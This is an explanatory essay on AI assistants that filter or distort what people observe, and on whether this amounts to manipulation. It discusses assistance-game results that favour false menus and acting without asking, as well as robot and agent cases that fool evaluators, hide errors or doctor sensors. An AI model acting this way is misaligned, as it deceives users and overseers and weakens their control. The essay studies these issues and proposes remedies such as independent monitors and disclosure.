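The assistant may also need information from the person. In another example, she schedules a job on a computing cluster and chooses between two machines. Some machines use graphics processors (GPUs), and others use ordinary processors (CPUs) made by either AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether the machine is GPU or CPU, and a little about who made the CPU. The assistant doesn't know these preferences, but it must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

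If both machines on offer are CPU machines, her choice shows only which manufacturer she prefers. The assistant can change the menu to make one look like a GPU machine. Her choice then shows the preference that matters later, although she gets a CPU machine either way.

In the paper's version, getting a machine from her preferred manufacturer is worth 1 point now, and getting the right kind of machine is worth 10 points later. Suppose each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way. With the true menu, she gets 1 point now, but the assistant has to guess later, which is worth 5 points on average, for a total of 6. With the false menu, she gets her preferred manufacturer half the time, which is worth 0.5 points on average, but the assistant then chooses correctly, for a total of 10.5.

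The filtered list leaves something out, but every version on it exists. Unlike the other examples, the menu offers the person a machine that does not exist, and she uses her choice on it. She gains more than she loses, but she gets a worse machine today than she could have had, and nobody has told her why.

She could give the assistant the same information without a false menu. For example, she might pick the first CPU machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, which would also earn 10.5 on average. She and the assistant would need to agree on this code beforehand, and she would have to ignore which of the two machines she actually wants. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They prove that in some games, every optimal pair of policies requires either the person to give up immediate reward to signal or the assistant to interfere.

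The obvious alternative is for the assistant to ask her. By Theorem 5.3, if both players can send each other unlimited messages, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere and she can take what she sees at face value and choose what she wants. The authors reply that asking is reasonable for a single decision but would be tiresome for many. This is a weak defence of the example, because one question about GPUs and CPUs would settle every later decision of the same kind.

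Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which a person can signal her goal without giving anything up. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. After two blocks are in place, the first shape needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The second shape needs the next block at the side. A robot that assumes people think only about the building will expect someone who wants the first shape to put the next block at the side half the time. Suppose she wants the second shape, but the robot starts out 75 per cent confident that she wants the first. After she puts a block at the side, it is still 60 per cent confident in the first shape and completes the wrong one.

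A robot does better if it expects her to consider what it will infer from her choice. If she wanted the first shape, she would put the block on top, because nobody who wanted the second would do that. A block at the side therefore indicates the second shape. This works because someone who wants the first shape has two equally good moves and can use the choice between them to communicate. The cluster user prefers one manufacturer, so she can't choose freely in this way, and the result narrows the case for false menus without removing it. The result also depends on people and robots reasoning about each other like this, which earlier researchers have questioned.

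### A summary instead of a manual

In both of these cases, one player has information that the other lacks and cannot simply pass it on. Emmons and colleagues' remaining reason for interference depends on the person making mistakes, and it applies even when neither player has private information.

She has to run a command with one of two options, called flags. The wrong flag is worth 0. The right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary that says only which flag is better. With the summary, she values the better flag at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

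The paper assumes that she chooses according to a Boltzmann rule, which makes mistakes more likely when the options are close in value. If the better flag appears to be worth v points more than the other, she picks it with probability

exp(βv) / (exp(βv) + 1),

where β is her sensitivity to differences in value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. The following figures are for β = 1.

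| What she reads | Apparent advantage of the better flag | Chance that she picks it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 4 × 0.982 = 3.93 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.731 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.994 |

The two cases with the manual are equally likely, so the manual yields (0.731 + 6.994) / 2 = 3.86 on average, slightly less than the summary. She picks the wrong flag about 13 per cent of the time with the manual and about 2 per cent with the summary. The averages are still close because most of her mistakes with the manual are minor.

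The paper's explanation is that a manual is long and easy to misread, but the formula has no term for length. The person in the model chooses worse because she learns from the manual that the choice hardly matters, and people might reasonably take less care in that situation. The calculation therefore supports a narrower claim than the explanation about manuals suggests.

The result also depends on her sensitivity. At β = 0.5, when she makes more mistakes, the manual is better, with 3.71 points against 3.52 for the summary. The two are equal at about β = 0.77, and above that the summary is better by less than 0.1 points. According to the appendix, the manual helps at low sensitivity because a difference of 7 is large enough to get her attention. At high sensitivity she rarely errs with either, and her remaining mistakes come mostly from cases where the manual shows a small difference. The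 summary's advantage at high sensitivity holds only when the information it omits concerns how much better the best option is. If that information could change which option is best, a sufficiently sensitive person would do better with it.

Emmons and colleagues did not test any of this on people. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, a 2025 user study, offers some indirect evidence. It reports that showing people an AI teammate's inferred goals made the collaboration feel better but did not necessarily improve performance, and it suggests that extra information can overload people working in real time. These findings are a reason to doubt that more information always helps, but they do not show that people do better when an assistant withholds it.

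### Single actions and whole policies

Hiding CUDA versions can give a person information if they know how the assistant chooses what to hide. If they know that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the remaining list which versions will work. Without this rule, someone who knows only that the assistant removed version 3 learns nothing about that version and can no longer see whether it is available.

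Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes if, at some step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that had the same effect on the state and the reward but gave a more informative signal to a person who knew the rule. The filter hides which incompatible versions are available, but it does not interfere in this sense, because no alternative rule gives her all the information the filter does and more.

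Theorem 4.7 shows that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere in this sense, even if the assistant has private information and cannot send messages. Information never hurts a perfect reasoner, and the theorem extends this principle to two players with a common goal. But it applies only to people who play optimally, so it does not cover the cluster user who simply picks what she likes or the error-prone reader of the manual.

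| Case | Does the action interfere? | Does the policy interfere? | What would make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding incompatible versions | Yes | No | A way for the assistant to tell her which versions work |
| Showing a false menu | Yes | Yes | Messages in both directions, or an agreed code |
| Giving a summary | Yes | Yes | A person who always picks the better option |

The definition for policies is very broad because it covers physical actions as well as displays. An assistant that knows a door is locked could reveal this by visibly trying the handle, so leaving the handle alone counts as interference, although few people would call it that.

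Emmons and colleagues also prove that a person who knows the rules of the game and the assistant's policy can form beliefs as well calibrated as the judge's in the prosecutor example, even when the assistant interferes with what she observes. Interference can leave her less certain, but it need not make her systematically wrong. If the policy changes between rounds, she also needs to know how it changes. If she is unsure which policy the assistant follows, she needs only calibrated probabilities over the possible policies. Because her beliefs can stay calibrated, Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception".

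In the cluster example, the assistant can learn the person's preference even if she knows about the trick, so the example does not require secrecy. Suppose that all possible pairs of machines are equally likely, that half of them consist of two CPU machines, and that the assistant always shows one GPU and one CPU machine. A person who knew this would think any menu had a 50 per cent chance of being false. She would still choose by the labels, because they matter when the menu is true and make no difference on average when it is false.

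### When asking is itself a signal

A companion study, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), examines when an assistant that shares a person's goals would act without giving her the chance to stop it. In the paper's example, she wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant has a piece of code and knows only whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations of system version and code type are equally likely.

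| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0 points. If the assistant always asks before running it, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields 1 point on average. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to 1.75. She can no longer stop the assistant from running old code, but when it asks, she knows the code is modern.

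Garber and colleagues prove that more informative observations never lower the reward when both players coordinate perfectly. They also consider a person who decides only from what she sees and infers nothing from the fact that the assistant asked. Because of this limit, better observations can sometimes lower the shared reward, and a helpful assistant may then have a reason to withhold information from her. The filtered list, by contrast, helps the person whether or not she infers anything from the filtering.

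### Choosing among five products

To see how much a helpful assistant should hide, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping task. Each of five products has two qualities, which are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the product's value is their sum. The person sees one quality of every product, while the assistant sees the other quality of only some products. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, from none to four, and the person chooses among the rest according to the Boltzmann rule, based only on the quality she can see.

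The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest quality on its side, counting a quality it cannot see as 0.5. Hiding a product conveys some of what the assistant knows but removes an option the person might have rated highly. The researchers varied the person's sensitivity from 0.01 to 100 while the assistant saw two qualities, and separately varied the number of qualities the assistant saw from zero to five. They ran 30,000 trials to estimate the average reward in each setting.

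When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so choosing for her, even though it knew less than she did. As her choices became less random, heavy filtering reduced the reward more. When the assistant saw nothing that she did not, each additional hidden product reduced the reward, as Theorem 4.2 would suggest. The more the assistant saw, the more hiding products helped, up to a point.

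Exact calculations of the averages show the same pattern as the simulations, both for a person who chooses completely at random and for one who always picks the best product she can see.

| Products hidden | Random choice, assistant sees 2 qualities | Best choice, assistant sees none | Best choice, assistant sees 2 | Best choice, assistant sees all 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
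| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

Filtering helps a careful shopper modestly. Even an assistant that sees all five qualities raises her average by only about 0.08, and it provides no gain if it hides four products.

### An assistant with another employer

These results show that, as Emmons and colleagues write, "not all observation interference is inherently bad". But every proof assumes that the assistant and the person have the same reward, and someone who sees a short list usually can't tell from the list whether they do.

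*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes a scenario in which the assumption fails. A customer asks an AI shopping assistant for help choosing a laptop, but the assistant represents the store. Suppose such an assistant hides three of the five products in the game above and keeps the two with the highest profit margins. If margins are unrelated to value, a customer who always picks the best visible product averages 1.17, compared with 1.33 without a filter and 1.42 with a helpful assistant that saw every product's quality. Both assistants show her two products, and she can't tell from the screen which assistant chose them.

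She loses about 0.17 from the store's filter and gains only about 0.08 from the helpful one, so if she could turn the filter off, she should leave it on only if she thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that it was the helpful one. If the store earned more on worse products, she would need to be even more confident.

The result about calibrated beliefs doesn't remove this difficulty. The judge knew the prosecutor's policy, but his evidence still did not help her reach more correct verdicts. A customer rarely knows even that much. She would need to know the assistant's rule for hiding products, or at least have well-founded probabilities for the rules it might follow, and a single short list gives her little basis for either.

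*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the agent's reward depends on what the evaluator observes. A monitor examines the full record of what the agent did, compares it with what the evaluator saw, and writes a critique. A fixed verifier then scores the critique. The monitor earns this score v, and the agent receives

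reward for the observation − λ × v,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the installation log, hiding a failure raised its apparent value from −4 to −2. If v is 1 for a verified deception and 0 otherwise, and λ is 4, then hiding stops paying once the monitor exposes it more than half the time. This requires a monitor with access to the full record, and a verifier that can recognise deception when the monitor points it out. It would also have to leave helpful filters alone, or the penalty would discourage them too.

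A simpler protection is to tell the person what the assistant has left out. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override them. A software list might state that it has hidden six incompatible versions and offer a button to show them. This would keep most of the filter's convenience, and a user who looked at the hidden versions could sometimes discover that the filter did not serve her. Disclosure would help less with the manual, because the person might open it and make the mistakes the summary was meant to prevent.

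Full disclosure can also be worse than partial disclosure when an adversary receives the same information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) considers an AI that advises both players in a zero-sum game, a defender and an attacker, who each trust it. In some of these games, telling both players everything leaves the defender's average payoff at 1/2, while revealing only part of the information raises it to 3/4. The defender benefits from being well informed but also needs the attacker to remain ignorant, so an assistant that fully shared the defender's goals would choose partial disclosure.

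## Whether controlling the evidence is manipulation

A hand that hovers in front of a ball and an assistant that shortens a list of software both affect a person's decision by changing what the person sees. Neither is manipulation in the narrow sense, because neither changes the person's values, emotions or way of reasoning. But many philosophers use the word more broadly, and some count planted evidence among the clearest examples.

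### What philosophers mean by manipulation

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares manipulation to moving levers in another person's mind. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. People's beliefs should be true, and they should attend to all and only the relevant facts when making a decision. Their desires should match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions should suit the situation. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals.

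A person can manipulate someone without lying. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects money for a good cause but does not mention how much of it pays for overheads and large salaries. Another is Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, who uses hints and a misplaced handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. The charity controls the evidence by leaving out a relevant fact, and Iago does so by drawing attention to a misleading one. Noggle calls both manipulation.

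The account does require an intention. Whether an act is manipulative depends on what the manipulator believes would be ideal for the victim, just as lying depends on the speaker believing that the statement is false. Noggle therefore accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears he sincerely thinks are justified does not manipulate, although what he does may be even worse. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the general idea that manipulation is a kind of trickery the most influential one, but argues that it fails.

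Noggle also excludes from manipulation cases where someone changes the victim's circumstances rather than the victim. He compares the difference to herding cattle versus riding a horse. Deleting a program so that nobody can install it would be herding. Controlling evidence is harder to classify, because it changes circumstances in order to change a belief. When an agent edits a log, it changes a file, but the edit affects the rating only through what the evaluator believes about the file. The handkerchief, too, has its effect only through a belief.

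*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts a person's decision by exploiting their weaknesses, whether or not it involves false beliefs. Persuasion, by contrast, appeals openly to the person's power to decide, and coercion restricts their acceptable options.

Some of the practices that worry them come from the ride-hailing company Uber. Its app showed drivers maps that mixed current demand for rides with predicted demand, and told drivers who tried to stop work that they were $10 short of earning $330. The maps controlled the drivers' evidence about where they could earn more. The $330 message could be accurate, and it worked because people like to reach even arbitrary targets.

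Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) say in a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, that online manipulation targets and exploits people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". It is unclear whether blocking a camera exploits such a vulnerability. The robot hand did exploit one in its evaluators if any gap in a person's knowledge counts, but not if the term covers only weaknesses in how people decide, such as the pull of an arbitrary target.

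In medical ethics, *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) places manipulation between persuasion and coercion, and distinguishes manipulating information from manipulating a person's options or psychology. A doctor who conceals a drug's side effects manipulates information. A doctor who lets a patient see how upset the doctor would be at a refusal puts pressure on the patient, even if the patient is fully informed about the drug. Under this scheme, controlling the evidence is manipulation, but of a different kind from that pressure.

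Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or damages a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) quotes Joseph Raz's remark that it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this view, deception can be a separate wrong, one that gives false information to a person whose reasoning still works. The entry adds that the idea of bypassing reason is hard to define. Taken literally, it covers little beyond hypnosis and an imaginary kind of subliminal advertising, but a looser reading includes dressing up for a job interview.

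### Manipulation without a human manipulator

All of these accounts were originally about people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares them and identifies four features that a definition for AI might include: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. One can check for this by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and looking for a path from the system's decision to its reward that passes through the person. The robot hand's position affected the image, which affected the evaluator's judgment, which affected the reward. But nearly every system that people rate has such a path, and so does a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises to help students learn. A system with this incentive also may not act on it, since training may never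 find the behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The diamond vault's AI easily meets this condition, because it predicts what the camera will show under each plan and picks the plan with the best rating. The trained robot hand probably does not. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to measure intent, especially in systems such as language models, whose representation of the world is hard to determine.

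*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a test of intention that Ward and colleagues developed for their definition of deception. In its example, one player knows whether their position is strong or weak and chooses whether to defend it or retreat. The other player sees the choice and decides whether to attack. If weakness is rare, the first player does best to defend every time, and the second attacks only when the first retreats. To test whether defending a weak position is an intentional bluff, suppose the second player was never going to attack. The first player would then be willing to retreat when weak, so the reason for the bluff was to prevent the attack, and the player intended to prevent it.

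The same test works for the installation log if the agent chooses its commands for the sake of the rating. If the evaluator would give the same rating whatever the log showed, the agent would have no reason to discard its error messages. It therefore discards them to affect the rating. The result is different for the robot hand. If someone moved the camera after training, the hand would presumably keep hovering in the old place. Only more training would move it, which suggests that the training procedure, not the finished hand, responds to what the evaluators see.

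Park and colleagues define deception by its systematic effect on beliefs, without requiring intention. In an appendix, they answer critics who say that a language model only plays roles. They reply that a model can learn to adopt a deceptive role, and that this is worth watching for regardless of one's views on machine minds.

The word "systematic" helps exclude accidents, as intention does in other definitions. Carroll and colleagues worry that a definition without intent would cover accidents such as harmful behaviour that a system tries once while exploring at random. The robot hand's first chance movements in front of the ball were accidents of this kind, but its later hovering was not, because training had selected it for its effect on the picture.

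The Stanford encyclopedia describes another account of manipulation that does not require a plan to mislead. Michael Klenk argues that a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them any reason to do what the manipulator wants. A training procedure that rewards only approval fits this description well, because it does not check whether a clip shows a real grasp. One could also blame the designers if they did not take enough care to prevent such influence.

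### Sound reasoning from bad material

The best argument that controlling the evidence is not manipulation is that the evaluator's judgment still works as it should. In the installation example, the evaluator still wants a working installation and sensibly weighs the possible explanations for a log with no error message, but doesn't know about the error. If someone recovered the discarded message and showed it to the evaluator, the evaluator would lower the rating.

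A guilt trip differs from deception because it can work even when its target knows every relevant fact, including what the other person is trying to do. On this view, an agent that hides an error wrongs its evaluator by deceiving them, and we need a separate word for influence that works on people who know the facts.

One reply is that planted evidence can fool a good reasoner too. If Othello had been calm and careful, and the handkerchief had been strong evidence of an affair, Iago would seem just as manipulative. Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulation exploits people's capacity to respond to reasons in order to make them respond badly, and need not disable that capacity. The vault's fake image exploits it in this way, since the image works only on someone who can recognise a diamond and knows what it means to see one.

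The argument also assumes that the missing fact can reach the evaluator, but the same system may control every channel through which it could arrive. If the vault's AI has doctored all the sensors, true information would still correct the rating, but knowing this doesn't help the owner. The prosecutor's judge, however, already knows everything the prosecutor knows, so only evidence that nobody has gathered would improve her verdicts.

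Someone who denies that this is manipulation can accept both replies and still distinguish bad material from damaged judgment. The dispute is then partly about how to use the word "manipulation". Noggle allows readers who do not share his sense of the word to treat it as a technical term for whatever his examples have in common. The distinction between bad material and damaged judgment remains under either usage, and it affects what one should do about the problem.

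### A decision the evaluator no longer makes

The best argument on the other side is based on the purpose of a rating, which is to let an evaluator decide which behaviour to reward or allow. If the system being judged can make the evidence look good whatever happens, the rating no longer depends on what the evaluator is trying to judge. The evaluator still gives the rating, but the system's behaviour has already determined it. The evaluator would also refuse to be used in this way if they knew about it.

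The encyclopedia also quotes Alan Strudler, who describes manipulation as a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The hovering hand fits this description, because its high ratings would have ended if anyone had told the evaluators that it always hovers. Good judgment doesn't protect evaluators who are unaware of this, because a reliable evaluator gives a convincing fake the same approval as a real success.

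A critic can object that people would reject much harmless influence if they knew about it, and would accept some influence that others find objectionable. Sarah Buss argues that a rational, autonomous person would not always refuse to be deceived or manipulated, and gives courtship as an example. She also argues that a manipulated person still makes their own choice. Defenders of the argument can answer that an evaluator has a more definite task than a suitor. Someone checking whether a robot can grasp has a clear reason to reject a method that hides the answer.

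Another objection is that every presentation leaves something out. A camera needs some angle, and a summary has to omit most of what happened. The encyclopedia discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice looks that steer people without forcing them. In its example, a man on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to push a job rival out of the door just before it closes. The push is not excused because some contact was unavoidable. Similarly, an agent has to leave something out of its report, but this does not entitle it to leave out the failures.

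The prosecutor is a harder case for this argument because the judge knows how he chose his investigation. Joel Rudinow, in an example the encyclopedia retells, describes a man who pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer to get into a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit anyone the police refer in this way. The man has exploited the rules that constrain her decision without giving her a false belief.

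The judge resembles the psychiatrist, with her rule of convicting whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence in place of the hospital's rules. According to the encyclopedia, the man did manipulate the psychiatrist, but in a different way from the police officer. Noggle classes Rudinow's cases as herding and sets them aside. If the prosecutor manipulates the judge, then manipulation requires neither a false belief nor a hidden method, and the argument from secrecy is too narrow. If he does not, her remaining complaint is about what a public prosecutor owes the court.

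### Consent and paternalism

Some people agree in advance to let others mislead them. Park and colleagues describe AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind trained to play the video game *StarCraft II*, in which players cannot see the whole map. AlphaStar learned to send troops to one area as a distraction. Its opponents saw real troops and drew a reasonable but false conclusion. AlphaStar controlled the evidence, but anyone who plays the game accepts that an opponent may do this. The encyclopedia says that trickery in games may not be wrong at all.

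Evaluators have not agreed to anything like this, but they could agree to see less. A reviewer might ask for a half-page report instead of a full record, knowing that it will leave out most of what the agent did. The reviewer can agree to a rule for what to omit, such as leaving out commands that succeeded, but can't approve each omission separately, because a reviewer who knew every omission would no longer need the report.

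Telling people about the rule may not be enough. In *Planned Parenthood of Central Missouri v. Danforth*, the US Supreme Court accepted a definition of informed consent as giving the patient information about what would be done and what would follow. In the part of their book titled *A Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp call this definition "profoundly inadequate" because it covers what the doctor does but not what the patient understands or authorises. A notice that an agent's reports omit "minor errors" has the same weakness if reviewers do not realise that a failed test counts as minor.

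An evaluator may also be judging on behalf of other people. A safety inspector might agree to read only good news, but the people who will use the building have not agreed to it. Consent therefore excuses a helpful filter on someone's own computer more easily than it excuses a selective report to an inspector.

Paternalism raises a different problem because the influencer means well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may be right on the whole, but it seems that an honest way to help would have been better, if there was one. Renzo argues that a paternalistic manipulator treats the other person's success as a goal but still decides for them how to pursue it.

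One can say the same about an assistant that hides a long manual because its user chooses better from a summary. The assistant and the user want exactly the same thing, so there is no conflict of interest. But the assistant could have offered the summary and left the manual one click away. The false menu on the computing cluster is harder to excuse, because the assistant creates a false belief and gives the user a worse machine today. On Noggle's account, deliberately trying to make her believe in a machine that does not exist is manipulation, even though she gains on balance. Anne Barnhill restricts manipulation to influence that is typically or likely not in the person's self-interest, so on her account this may not be manipulation.

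### Whether the evaluator's values stay untouched

Anyone who controls the evidence an evaluator sees can change many of her preferences as well as her beliefs. In the short run this doesn't change her final aims, but many preferences are about means, and those depend on what she believes. The vault's owner, for example, prefers the plan with the doctored camera because she thinks it will keep the diamond safe. Once she learns the truth, she no longer prefers that plan, though she still wants to keep the diamond.

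Whether such a change goes deeper depends partly on what happens when the evaluator learns the truth. Suppose an agent writes software for a reviewer and reports how fast it finished each program but never what broke afterwards. After a few months, the reviewer starts to prefer quick, untested programs. Someone then shows the reviewer a list of everything that broke. If the reviewer goes back to asking for tests, the preference depended on a false belief that untested programs were reliable. If the reviewer accepts the list and still cares more about speed, the selected reports have helped change the reviewer's standards.

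*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a way to describe the second outcome mathematically. In ordinary models of decision-making, a fixed reward function scores each step from one state to the next. Here the function is R_θ(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action, s′ is the next state and θ stands for the person's current standards. The AI's actions can change θ, so the same person can value the same step differently at different times.

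An invented example shows why this causes trouble. A reviewer will judge 100 programs, and at first values a tested program at 10 points and a quick one at 4. If the agent always delivers tested programs, these standards don't change. If it always delivers quick ones with selected reports, then after 20 programs the reviewer values a quick program at 12 points and a tested one at 6.

| Standards used to add up the points | 100 tested programs | 100 quick programs |
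|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's original standards | 1,000 | 400 |
| The standards at the time of each rating | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| The reviewer's changed standards | 600 | 1,200 |

An agent that maximises the ratings as they come in will change the reviewer, because the 80 high ratings that follow outweigh the first 20 low ones. Judging everything by the reviewer's original standards would prevent this, but it would also ignore a reviewer who had learned from honest records that some of the tests were pointless. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight natural ways to define the goal in such settings and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Adding up the ratings also assumes that a point means the same before and after the reviewer changes, an assumption that philosophers dispute.

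None of this shows that evaluators' standards do drift. The conversations in which Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users were too short to test this. Some evidence comes from recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changes to such systems affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. Choosing what people see can apparently affect more than their beliefs, even if nothing they see is false. These studies don't establish that a professional reviewer would come to accept untested software.

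Bad changes are also difficult to identify because people's preferences change anyway. Some researchers compare a person with how they would have developed without the system. Carroll and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose this baseline. A person without a given recommender might read posts in order of date, use a competitor's recommender or avoid such sites. A company could make a fairer comparison for reviewers by giving a randomly chosen group of them the full records and checking whether that group's standards diverge from the other reviewers'.

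### Seven cases compared

The table applies the accounts to each case. The column on leading the evaluator astray follows Noggle, the one on secrecy follows Susser and colleagues, and the one on false beliefs follows Park and colleagues. The last column covers the harm that Carroll and colleagues discuss.

| Case | Meant to lead the evaluator astray? | Hidden? | Systematic false beliefs? | Evaluator worse off? |
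|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond vault | Only if a search can have intentions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Installation log | Depends on how the agent chooses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed booking | Not established | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents' false reports | Only if the agent has a plan | Yes | Yes, except for honest mistakes | Usually |
| Prosecutor | Arguable | No | No | No, but innocent defendants are |
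| Helpful software filter | No | Yes, unless the assistant discloses it | Yes, if she takes the list at face value | No |

If we ignore intention, the verdicts on the first five cases agree closely, because in each case the influence is hidden, produces false beliefs and leaves the evaluator worse off. Anyone who requires intention must establish how each system works before calling it manipulative, and there is often too little evidence to do that for AI agents' false reports.

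The prosecutor's entry under intention is arguable because he wants the judge not to know a relevant fact but never learns it himself. His entry under harm depends on what his investigation is compared with, since it leaves the judge no worse off than no investigation would but worse off than a full one would.

The filter raises the opposite problem, because a definition based only on hidden influence or false beliefs covers even a list that helps its user. Requiring harm would exclude the filter. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* instead excludes it by defining deception as causing false beliefs for outcomes that benefit the system itself. An assistant that aims only at the user's goal gains nothing at her expense, so it falls outside this definition. Telling the user about the filter would also end the secrecy, whereas the prosecutor's method is already open and that openness doesn't help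 the judge.

### Finding the right remedy

The failures need different remedies, whatever one calls them. If a more careful or more expert person judges the same clip correctly, the clip contained enough evidence and the failure was evaluator error. A better judge, more time, better instructions or a second opinion should help.

When a system controls the evidence used to judge it, evaluators need evidence that it does not control. If experts watching the same clip also get it wrong, but an ordinary evaluator with a side camera gets it right, then replacing the evaluator with an expert would not have fixed the error. For an AI agent's report, the independent evidence might be a log the agent cannot edit or a test someone else chose. As the vault example shows, the new source helps only as long as the system cannot reach or fool it too.

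Neither remedy restores altered values. An evaluator who has come to care about speed more than reliability will read an independent log correctly and approve the untested program anyway. A more expert evaluator who has been through the same months of selected reports may do the same. The company could bring in people who have not seen those reports, but the original evaluator's values would remain altered. Trying to change them back would be another attempt to influence someone's values and would need its own justification. Preventing such changes is easier. For example, the company could record evaluators' standards at the start and periodically ask whether they approve of how these have changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users of recommender systems similar questions, but warn that this would not avoid value judgments entirely.

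Real cases can combine these failures. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes per answer, and the answers contained both invented statistics and flawed arguments. The raters therefore needed a way to check the statistics as well as time to think. The gambler whom a chatbot encouraged did not need either of these.

### One European ban for both

Laws differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers manipulation and deception in the same clause, which bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision,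 leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the influence, but the clause covers techniques that have the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Before the Act was final, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* to interpret the word through incentives, intent and covertness. They warned against relying too heavily on covertness, since an open guilt trip can still be manipulative. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that one can attribute an intention to an AI system from its designers and users, the purpose of the product or its foreseeable effects. It adds that foreseeable harm could matter even without intention, as in negligence law.

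The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices distinguish manipulative techniques from deceptive ones. Manipulative techniques influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, for example by exploiting biases or emotional weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A chatbot that encourages a gambler's craving is using a manipulative technique, and one that invents a hotel booking is using a deceptive one. Since the clause bans both on the same conditions, a court would not have to decide whether controlling the evidence is manipulation.

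The requirement of significant harm would still exclude many of the cases. A false booking usually means an unpleasant evening for a traveller. Small harms can add up, as *Manipulation and the AI Act* points out about platforms that keep people scrolling. One session may only leave a load of laundry undone, but all the sessions together may take up years. The ban would be even harder to apply to an agent that chose its tests as the prosecutor chooses his investigations, because every result it reported would be accurate and the reviewer would know how it had chosen the tests.
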